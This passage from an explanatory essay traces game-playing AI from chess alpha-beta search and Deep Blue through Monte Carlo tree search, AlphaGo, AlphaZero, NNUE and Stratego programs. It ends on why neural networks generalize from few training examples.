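It also takes less work to show that a move is worse than the best one so far than to find out how much worse. In the small tree, White can already get 5 when the program starts on B. Once the program finds the 9 after B1, it can skip the 7 and go on to B2, because B1 doesn't hold White to 5. With refinements like these, chess programs searched trees within about 50% of the smallest possible size.

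### Selective and full-width search

The first chess programs ran on computers too slow to examine every move. *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and Its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* describes Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, which ran on a machine doing about 42,000 operations a second and examined only the seven moves that its rules rated best. This was Shannon's type B strategy, and most strong programs used it until the early 1970s.

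A selector that discards the best move can lose the game at once. If it keeps the best move 98% of the time, the chance that it never discards the best move in a 40-move game is 0.98^40, or about 45%, even counting only the choices at the top of the tree.

Chess, a program by Larry Atkin and David Slate of Northwestern University, changed most people's minds. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, versions up to 3.6 searched only selected moves and won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972. But Atkin and Slate expected the program's weaknesses to end its success. In 1973 they rewrote it and, in their words, "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", which they admitted looked more primitive. Chess 4.0 won that year's championship within a few months, and a later version became world computer champion in 1977.

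Those wins do not isolate the effect of full-width search, because the rewrite also changed the evaluation and the structure of the code. Chess 4.0 was also not the first full-width program. The Chess Programming Wiki lists two from 1970, Tech and Kaissa. The 1980 world championship ended in a tie between Belle, a full-width machine, and Chaos, one of the last selective programs. Belle won the playoff easily, and Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* treats this as perhaps the best evidence yet for deeper search. But Belle had special-purpose hardware, so its win does not isolate the effect of full-width search either.

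Programs later returned to selective search in a safer form. In null-move pruning, the program lets the opponent move twice in a row. If its own position is still too good for the opponent to allow, the program assumes that a real move would be at least as good and stops searching that position. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off not moving. In late move reductions, the program searches the moves it ranks low less deeply, then searches them again at full depth if one turns out better than expected. Unlike alpha-beta, both methods can miss good moves, but a poor first estimate no longer rules out a move permanently.

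Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the developers of one of the strongest chess engines, lists how many positions each version searches from the start of the game. Stockfish 18 searches about 8 million positions to reach depth 30 and 495 million to reach depth 50. The effective branching factor, the number that gives this total when raised to the power of the depth, is 1.70 at depth 30 and 1.49 at depth 50, compared with 35 for the game itself and about 6 for perfect alpha-beta. With perfect alpha-beta alone, reaching depth 50 would require searching about 8 × 10^38 positions.

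These depths are nominal, because the engine follows most lines for far fewer than 50 plies. A version can lower its branching factor by searching less thoroughly, so only games show whether the change makes it stronger. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17 in fast games, and about 16 times as much in slower ones. Better evaluation accounts for some of that gain.

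### What an extra ply is worth

A program that stops searching too early can treat a delayed loss as one it has avoided. Marsland describes a position in which a white bishop is about to win Black's queen. Black can block the bishop with four pawns, one after another, and White takes each of them. An eight-ply search shows Black losing four pawns and keeping the queen, although Black will lose the queen as well. Searching one or two plies deeper would expose this mistake, which programmers call the horizon effect.

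Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, measured the value of depth by having the machine play against itself with one side searching one ply deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) summarises the results. In the first experiment, published in 1982, each extra ply between three and eight added an average of 246 rating points. The average was 217 in a larger 1983 experiment, which covered depths from four to nine. Thompson roughly extrapolated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would contend for the world title.

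Each match had only 20 games, too few to measure the value of an extra ply precisely. In one match, the four-ply version scored 5.5 points against the five-ply version. By the formula Heinz uses, the 95% range for its true scoring rate runs from about 8% to 47%, so the extra ply could have been worth anything from 20 to 425 rating points. Heinz argued that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and then played 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6 at depths from 5 to 12 plies. These games gave statistically solid evidence of diminishing returns. As depth increased, the deeper version won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same.

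The trend also appears in Stockfish. Searching eight plies instead of seven adds about 190 points, while searching 18 instead of 17 adds about 52. In the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength*, Robert Hyatt also estimated about 50 points per ply for modern programs, but noted that an extra ply now often less than doubles the search time. In Belle's day, it multiplied the time by five or six.

### Deep Blue and the 10^120 games

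IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed in the 1997 match as 200 million positions a second. At that speed, the machine could score 3.6 × 10^10 positions in three minutes, the usual time for a move. Even if each position counted as a complete game, Deep Blue would have looked at about 4 × 10^-110 of Shannon's 10^120 games before each move. This fraction is the share s in the size argument.

Without pruning, the same 3.6 × 10^10 positions would cover just under seven plies at 35 moves per position. With perfect alpha-beta pruning they would cover about 13, close to the 12 that Deep Blue usually reached. Its average speed in searches of more than a minute was nearer 126 million positions a second, but using that speed would reduce the estimated depth by only about a quarter of a ply.

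### Why this did not work for Go

Deep Blue could score so many positions because its chips calculated each score in a short, fixed time. Adding up the values of the pieces already gives a useful estimate in chess. In Go, every stone is worth the same, and the score depends on which groups of stones will survive, which often takes a separate search to determine.

People usually blamed the size of the board for computers' weakness at Go. Players also use a 9 × 9 board, with 81 points, which can test that explanation. There are at most 81 moves at the start and about one fewer after each stone, so a 60-ply game averages around 50 moves per position. In the best case, an eight-ply alpha-beta search then examines about 12.5 million final positions, only four times as many as in chess. The small board also has fewer legal positions than chess. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* puts the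 number at about 10^38, compared with about 5 × 10^44 for chess.

Programs took much longer to master 9 × 9 Go than chess, and size cannot explain the delay because the two games are similar in size. The first win by a program against a professional in an even 9 × 9 game listed on computer-go.info, a site that records games between people and Go programs, came in March 2008, when MoGo won one game of three against Catalin Taranu. Fuego later became the first program to win such a game against a top-ranked player, according to the University of Alberta's *Computer Go Research*. In November 2012, fifteen years after Deep Blue's victory, three professionals won all six of their 9 × 9 games against Zen, one of the strongest programs. Part of the delay reflects effort, since nobody spent as much on 9 × 9 Go as IBM spent on chess.

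On the full board, programmers wrote rules and patterns to choose a few plausible moves and judge which groups were safe. The resulting programs looked respectable when they played one another. In August 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur ranked 6-dan, played one of the best, The Many Faces of Go, and gave it a 29-stone handicap. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Müller (2001) describes how the program kept fighting as if the game were even instead of protecting its lead. It lost two large groups, the second through a weakness linking two areas that each looked secure, and Müller won by six points. A few months later the same program won the main computer tournament of the year.

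That game makes the programs look weaker than they usually were, because people who know a program can learn to exploit it. computer-go.info gives the example of Jean-loup Gailly, a middling amateur who had studied HandTalk's weaknesses and beat it after giving it 17 stones. HandTalk had needed only 11 stones to win two games out of three against trainee professionals in Taiwan in 1997. But with nine stones, the best programs lost every game in such matches in 1998, 1999 and 2000.

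### Sampling whole games

Go positions are hard to score in the middle of a game but easy to score at the end, when the board is nearly full. A program can therefore evaluate a position by playing random moves for both sides until the game is over, repeating this many times, and calculating the fraction of games won. The moves are random except that neither side fills the small internal spaces that keep its own groups alive. *Monte Carlo Go*, a 1993 paper by the physicist Bernd Brügmann, described a program that worked this way and used no knowledge of Go except the rules. It reached about 25 kyu on the 9 × 9 board, which is near beginner level.

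The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the number of games sampled and hardly at all on the number of possible games. If the true rate is 50%, 100 random games give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 10,000 games give half a point. These figures are the same whether the position has 10^20 possible continuations or 10^300, just as the error in an opinion poll barely depends on the size of the country.

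However, the average measures the result between random players, and taking more samples doesn't change that. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds the one correct reply out of 50. Random opponents miss it 98% of the time, so the move looks excellent, but any competent player will find the reply.

Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 in the program Crazy Stone, corrects this by building a tree out of the samples. Each sample has four steps:

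1. The program starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing at each position a move that has done well so far, until it reaches a move it has not tried.
2. It adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. It plays random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. It records the result at every position it passed through.

The program picks Black's moves by how well they have done for Black, and White's by how well they have done for White, so the samples soon concentrate on strong replies. The move that looked 98% good looks worse once the program has found the right reply to it a few times. After thousands of samples, the program plays the move it has sampled most.

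The difficult part is the choice in step 1. If the program always takes the move with the best record, it may abandon a good move after a few unlucky samples. If it spreads its samples evenly, it wastes most of them. Gamblers facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds have the same problem, which mathematicians call the multi-armed bandit. In September 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, which applied a known solution to trees under the name UCT. At each position the program chooses the move with the highest value of

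mean result + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of samples that have gone through the move, N is the number that have gone through the position, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. The second term is large for moves with few samples and shrinks as they get more.

Take a position with 100 samples spread over three moves, and let c be 1.

| Move | Samples | Wins | Mean | Exploration term | Total |
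|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Y | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Z | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program samples Z next, although Z has the worst record, because ten samples give only a rough estimate of its value. If Z loses four more games in a row, its total drops to 0.86 and the program samples Y. With c at 0.3, the program would have sampled X instead of Z. Programmers tune c by experiment. Most Go programs also used other guides, such as patterns from expert games, to decide which moves to try first.

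Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT settles on the best move as the number of samples grows, but not that it does so in the time available for a move. UCT can miss a line that works only if one side plays a long series of exact moves, because random play almost never finds them all. In a game in September 2008, MoGo, running on 800 processor cores, spent moves 39 to 73 chasing stones in a ladder, a zigzag pursuit whose outcome depends on what lies at the far end. Its opponent could escape there and won easily.

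### Handicap games against professionals

The site computer-go.info lists no full-board games between programs and professionals in 2006 or 2007. The table gives some of its results from the following years. Professional ranks run from 1 dan to 9 dan.

| Date | Professional | Program | Handicap stones | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | MoGo | 9 | Taranu |
| August 2008 | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | MoGo | 9 | MoGo |
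| September 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Crazy Stone | 8 | Crazy Stone |
| December 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Crazy Stone | 7 | Crazy Stone |
| July 2010 | Ping-Chiang Chou, 4 dan | Zen | 6 | Zen |
| August 2011 | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | Zen | 5 | Zen |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | Zen | 4 | Zen |
| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 4 | Crazy Stone |
| March 2015 | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | DolBaram | 4 | DolBaram |
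| March 2015 | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 3 | Cho |
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, 2 dan | AlphaGo | 0 | AlphaGo, 5–0 |

A single game is weak evidence of a program's strength, and the professionals won many others at the same handicaps. But programs needed 11 stones against trainees in 1997, and by 2012 they were beating a 9-dan professional with four. Faster hardware was not the main reason. MoGo used 3,200 processor cores for its nine-stone win in August 2008, Crazy Stone won with eight stones a month later on an eight-core machine, and Zen beat Takemiya using 22 cores.

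John Tromp, the 2-dan amateur whose count of legal Go positions appeared earlier, beat the program The Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010 to settle a $1,000 bet. In a rerun in January 2012, he lost 3–1 to another program, Zen.

After that the programs stalled against professionals. They won with a four-stone handicap in March 2012 and still needed four stones in March 2015, and the site lists no win over a professional with a smaller handicap before AlphaGo's. So the straight-line forecast of even games by 2016 got the date right but did not predict three years of almost no progress. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to choose moves and judge positions.

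## How learned evaluation beat the best Go players

AlphaGo grew its search tree from samples, as Crazy Stone had since 2006, but it used two neural networks to choose which moves to explore and to score the positions it reached. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, and the value network estimates who will win from that position. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the two networks as ways to shrink the b^d lines of play in the size argument. The policy network reduces b because the program concentrates its samples on the few moves that look plausible. The value network reduces d because the program can stop partway through a game and score the position. A program that considered 5 moves per position instead of 250 and stopped after 10 plies instead of 150 would have about 10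 million lines to examine instead of 10^360. AlphaGo had no fixed width or depth, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

Chess programs had always reduced the search depth d by scoring unfinished games. According to Silver and colleagues, people believed this was intractable in Go because of the game's complexity. The people who held this belief were applying the argument about search-space size to judging positions as well as to searching them.

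### Training the policy network

A neural network turns its input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using many numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the output closer to the desired one. AlphaGo's networks received the board as a 19 × 19 image, with facts about each point such as the colour of its stone and how many empty points its group touches.

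DeepMind first trained a neural network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on the KGS Go server. For each position, training raised the probability the network gave to the move the human had played. On positions kept out of training, the network's top choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

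The next stage trained the network to win instead of to imitate. A copy of the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This took 1.28 million games and one day on 50 graphics processors. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without doing any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Earlier networks that had learned only from human games won 11% against Pachi.

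### Why the value network first failed

DeepMind first trained the value network to predict the winner from each position in the human games. The average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The network had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, a failure called overfitting.

Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and have the same winner. The 29.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games, so the network could do well in training by memorising who won each game.

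The fix was to play 30 million new games and keep one position from each. The program picked a random move number up to 450 and let the network trained on human games play up to that point. It then made one legal move at random, and the stronger self-play network finished the game for both sides. The program stored the position just after the random move, together with the result. The value network trained on this data had an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

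So each training example required a whole game, which was practical because the computer could play the games itself and record the winner. A single run of the finished network was nearly as accurate as averaging the results of many games played out by the stronger policy network, and took 15,000 times less computing.

### How the search used both networks

The search chose which move to sample next with a rule like UCT's, but it multiplied the exploration term by the policy network's probability for the move, called its prior. At each position the program picks the move with the highest value of

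mean result + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the prior and the other symbols mean the same as in UCT. The table applies this rule to the three moves in the earlier UCT example, with c = 1 and invented priors.

| Move | Samples | Mean | Prior | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Y | 30 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Z | 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

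UCT would sample Z next. The new rule samples X, because the network thinks Z unlikely to be good and its ten samples agree.

The effect is larger for moves the program has never tried. Plain UCT tries every legal move once before it tries any move twice, which takes many samples at 250 moves per position. Suppose that under the new rule an untried move has a mean of 0 and the best alternative has a total of 0.6. The program tries the move after 36 samples of the position if its prior is 10%, but only after 360,000 if its prior is 0.1%. AlphaGo set c to 5, which greatly reduces both numbers, but the program still tries unlikely moves much later than likely ones.

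A low prior delays the search of a move but doesn't rule the move out, whereas the selectors in early chess programs could permanently discard the best move. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a famous 37th move. According to David Silver, who led the project, AlphaGo's network estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose that move.

The network trained on human moves guided the search better than the stronger self-play version did. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans choose a wider range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

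When a sample reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged two scores for the position, one from the value network and one from a rollout, a game played quickly to the end. A small policy chose the rollout moves. It matched human moves only 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network.

### AlphaGo with parts removed

DeepMind tested versions of AlphaGo with parts switched off, on one machine with five seconds per move. In versions without the policy network, the search got its priors from simple patterns.

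| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2890 |
| No value network | 2416 |
| No rollouts | 2177 |
| No policy network | 2077 |
| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1929 |
| Value network and search only | 1655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Rollouts and search only | 1457 |

Removing any one of the three parts lowered the program's rating by about 470 to 810 points, but each weakened version still rated higher than Crazy Stone. The rollouts helped even though they played badly, probably because their mistakes differed from the value network's. They scored finished games exactly but reached those results through weak moves, whereas the value network estimated the result of strong play imprecisely. The table does not show that Go programs in general need rollouts, since DeepMind dropped them a year later.

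The full single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four stones, the handicap with which programs had been beating professionals. The larger version, which ran on many machines, beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games but only 3–2 in the faster informal games played on the same days. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in the formal match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

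For the match against Lee, DeepMind used larger networks and trained the value network on games that AlphaGo had played with search, instead of games between policy networks without search. The next version relied on this idea completely.

### One training cycle of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo started from human games and used some handmade inputs, such as whether a stone could escape from a ladder. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, started from random weights and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, lists the knowledge still built in: the rules, the scoring, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. A single network gave both the move probabilities and the value, and the search used no rollouts.

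Training repeated this cycle:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program chooses moves in proportion to how often the search sampled them, so that the games differ. After that it plays the most-sampled move.
2. For each position, the program stores the share of samples that each move received and who eventually won.
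3. Training draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. It adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the stored shares, and its value closer to the result.
4. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and generates the next games.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40%, and the search then uses 1,200 of its 1,600 samples on A, 300 on B and 100 on C. The program stores these shares (75%, 19% and 6%) and trains the network to match them, which raises its probability for A. The search usually finds better moves than the network proposes because it looks ahead. Training teaches the network to propose those moves without searching, so the next search starts from better proposals and finds better moves again.

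The quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result (+1 or −1), v is the network's prediction of it, π is the search's share for each move and p is the network's probability. The 55% threshold guards against promoting a network that was merely lucky. Between equal players, the standard error over 400 games is 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is two standard errors above an even score.

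After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's machine-learning chips to the older program's 48. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. The self-taught player rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred new ones. It was late to understand ladders, which human beginners learn early.

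### Network alone and network with search

A second run used a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games, or about 1,160 cycles of 25,000 games each. DeepMind then rated the resulting program against earlier versions at five seconds per move.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
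| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |

Without search, the program ran the network once and played the most probable move. It still came within 90 rating points of the version that beat the European champion using search on 176 graphics processors. Search added 2,130 points. By the rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though ratings this far apart are too uncertain to take that figure literally.

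The network's strength also depended on search, because search produced every move it learned to imitate. Playing without search therefore reduces computation during a game, but the network still relies on lookahead done during training.

### How much of Go the program saw

The number of positions AlphaGo Zero evaluated during training is roughly

29 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations ≈ 9 × 10^12

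or about 10^13. The game length of 200 moves is an assumption. With 150 moves, the usual figure in complexity estimates, the product is 7 × 10^12. It overstates the number of different positions, because many samples revisit positions that the program has already seen.

Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so the program evaluated at most about 1 in 2 × 10^157 of them. It learned from even fewer, because only the roughly 6 billion positions that occurred in its games became training examples. The 3.1 million training batches drew about the same number in total.

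We can also estimate s, the share of all lines that the size argument requires a program to examine before each move. At 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, AlphaGo Zero ran about 20,000 in the five seconds it had per move. Even if each simulation counted as a complete game, that would be 2 × 10^-356 of the 10^360 games. Deep Blue's share in chess was about 4 × 10^-110. AlphaGo Zero needed a much smaller share, even though Go is the larger game, because each of its evaluations was more useful.

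### AlphaZero, Stockfish and positions per second

Later in 2017 DeepMind applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go and called the program AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it learned chess in nine hours from 44 million games against itself. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish at one minute per move, winning 28 and drawing 72.

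AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, almost 900 times as many. This ratio is a poor measure of the total computing each used, because AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each position and ran on four specialised chips. Its training also used 5,000 such chips to generate games.

Chess programmers objected that the match had handicapped Stockfish by giving it little memory for its transposition table and a fixed time per move instead of a clock it could manage. DeepMind answered with a match of 1,000 games at three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won again by a smaller margin, with 155 wins, 6 losses and the rest drawn.

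Fast search remained useful after this. Stockfish's developers kept alpha-beta search and replaced the evaluation function with a neural network. The network uses a design that Yu Nasu introduced for shogi in 2018, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network", with the initials reversed). It is small enough to run millions of times per second on an ordinary processor.

The network saves computation in its first layer. Each input is on when a particular statement is true, such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on e5". Each side has about 41,000 inputs, but at most 30 are on at once. Each input has a column of numbers, and the first layer adds up the columns for the inputs that are on. An ordinary move turns one input off and another on, so the program subtracts one column and adds another instead of starting again. It has to recalculate a side's total only when that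 side's king moves, because the king's square is part of every statement.

Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first official version with such a network. Its developers said that it would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs against Stockfish 11 as it lost, where a game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed. The first networks learned from the scores of Stockfish's own searches, and later ones also learned from games by Leela Chess Zero, a public project modelled on AlphaZero. In 2023 the developers removed the handwritten evaluation, which had descended from Shannon's list of piece values and pawn weaknesses.

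### Chess without search

In February 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested how well a neural network could play chess with no lookahead. They took 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to score the legal moves in each position, which produced about 15 billion examples. A network with 270 million weights learned to predict the scores. To play, it scored each legal move once and chose the highest. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Lichess ratings run higher than official ones, so this does not show that the network was as strong as the world champion.

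Later in 2024 Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers matched that network's strength with about one-thirtieth of the computation per position, by using a better way to represent how the squares relate to one another.

Here too the training data depended on lookahead, since Stockfish searched before it scored each move. The network's input was also only the current board, so the program needed a separate check to avoid drawing a won game by repetition. Still, a player that examines about 35 positions per turn can beat nearly all humans at a game with 10^44 positions.

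### Guessing the pieces in Stratego

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position. In the board game Stratego, where the aim is to capture the enemy Flag, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the game starts, and the opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. Each player can choose from more than 10^33 arrangements. Players must also bluff, so the value of a move depends on what the opponent would infer from it.

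Poker programs had handled hidden cards by keeping track of every hand an opponent might hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 such hands, and the computation required grows with that number. DeepMind (2022) described game tree search as "not sufficiently scalable" for Stratego and introduced DeepNash, a program that learned to play the game without it. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, but in demonstrations at the 2023 world championship it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

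Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, then made search work. Their program, Ataraxos, has a policy and value network that learned from 163 million games against itself, and a separate belief network that predicts the hidden pieces. The belief network also learned from self-play games, where every piece's true identity is available. It uses what the player can see, including how pieces have moved, to predict the hidden pieces one at a time, row by row, taking earlier predictions into account. There is only one Marshal, for instance, so once the network has put it on one square it should not put it on another.

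Before each move, Ataraxos samples a set of complete boards this way. On each board it tries its candidate moves, uses the policy network to play both sides for up to 40 plies, and scores the final positions with the value network. It averages each move's scores over all the boards and shifts its move probabilities toward the moves with higher averages, while keeping them close to the policy network's original probabilities. It picks a move at random according to the new probabilities, so the opponent cannot predict it.

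The method needs only about a thousand of these playouts per move because, as with sampled games of Go, the number of possibilities hardly affects the error of an average. But the samples have to be realistic, and Sokota and colleagues measured how much this matters by changing the source of the guesses.

| Version | Rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search, guesses that assume random play | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
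| Search, guesses from the belief network | 2218 | 2177–2266 |

Better guesses appear to account for more than half of the gain, though the ranges for the last two versions overlap slightly. Limiting how far search could depart from the policy network mattered much more. Without that limit, the rating fell to 1733 because the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share.

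Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom a fellow competitor called the best Stratego player ever. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks, knew that the program would not adapt to his play, and earned extra money for wins and draws, so he had the opportunity and a reason to look for a weakness. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. The work appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026. Ataraxos succeeded without going through every possibility. Gabriele Farina, the paper's senior author, told Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that real tasks with hidden information have "just too many" possibilities to go through them all.

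The same techniques worked in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Without search, the policy network won 50-game series against three of the top four players. Its closest result was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search added, the program beat him with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws, although he had had 50 games to study its style.

Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players capture territory they can only partly see, gave a similar result. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

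### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

By 2026 the strongest Go programs were so far ahead of people that humans needed a handicap for a competitive match. In July Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, starting each with two stones on the board, and won the match 2–1. KataGo is a public program built on AlphaGo Zero's method. Its author, David Wu, also wrote Sharp, the program that won the Arimaa prize in 2015.

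Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points. According to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, this was the first official win by a professional over KataGo, even with a two-stone handicap. Two days later, Shin won the third game by 11.5 points.

The time limits also favoured Shin. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. It values the two stones at about 17 points. Shin planned to protect that lead by settling large areas early and avoiding fights. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he began the third game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning.

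On those figures, KataGo gained about 13 points on Shin during the second game and about 7 during the third. That probably overstates its advantage a little, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety.

PC Gamer's headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the grandmaster's handicap, which greatly changes what the result means. In March 2015 programs still needed four handicap stones to beat a top professional, but eleven years later the best human player needed a handicap to beat a program. People have also beaten KataGo in even games by steering it into a kind of position that it misjudges.

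## Why training on few positions is enough

AlphaGo Zero learned from about 6 billion of Go's 2 × 10^170 positions, so nearly every position in its later games was new to it. A program that only stored the best move for each position it had studied could not have played those games, because no stored move would help with any other position. It would need one entry per position, so the table would grow with the size of the game.

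A neural network uses the same weights for every position, so the number of weights it needs depends on how complicated the pattern is, and hardly at all on how many positions the pattern covers. The chess network that reached grandmaster level without search has 270 million weights, while chess has almost 5 × 10^44 positions. In Nim, the extreme case, a table for 140 piles of up to 140 tokens needs about 10^301 entries, but the rule about binary columns fits in a sentence. A learner that worked out the rule from a few thousand examples would be right about all the other positions too.

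The difficulty is that an enormous number of wrong functions also agree with those few thousand examples.

### A count of the functions that fit

There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs of 10 bits, each 0 or 1. A function that answers yes or no to each input is a list of 1,024 answers, so there are 2^1024 such functions, about 10^308. If a learner knows the right answers for 900 inputs, the other 124 could have any answers, so 2^124 functions, about 2 × 10^37, still fit everything the learner knows.

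For each unseen input, exactly half of those functions output yes. A learner that picks one at random will get about 62 of the 124 right, the same as by tossing a coin. Only about one function in 10^21 gets at least 90% of them right. More examples don't help predict the inputs that remain unseen. Even with 1,023 answers known, two functions remain, and they give different outputs for the last input.

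This is the size argument applied to learning. It gives every function equal weight, much as Bob Myers gave every line of play in Go equal weight when he predicted that champion-level programs would arrive in the 22nd century.

The result changes if the learner considers only N functions, with the true one among them. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs agrees with m randomly drawn examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such function on the list survives all the examples is therefore at most N × e^(−εm). Setting that chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

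ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every listed function that fits the examples has an error rate below ε. With 900 random examples, 99% confidence and a list of 2^40 functions, the most that 40 bits can describe, the error rate is at most 3.6%. For all 2^1024 functions the bound is 79%, which is useless because guessing is wrong only half the time. The bound depends on the list's length N only through its logarithm, so making the list a million times longer adds just 1.5 percentage points.

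### Networks that can memorise random labels

A neural network doesn't choose from a short list of possible functions. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same networks, with the same settings, on the same photographs with a random class assigned to each.

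| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 10.5% |

In every case the network matched the labels on at least 99.8% of its training photographs, even when those labels were random. Learning the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

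So these networks had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Just as many functions fit the training photographs with real labels as with random ones, so counting functions cannot explain why Inception scored 86% on new photographs after training on real labels and 10% after training on random ones. The difference was that the real labels depended on what was in the picture. When Zhang and his co-authors randomised only some of the labels, accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

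The usual safeguards against memorising don't explain the difference either. One of them, weight decay, penalises large weights during training. Removing it lowered Inception's accuracy on new photographs from 86.0% to 85.8%.

### Bias toward simple functions

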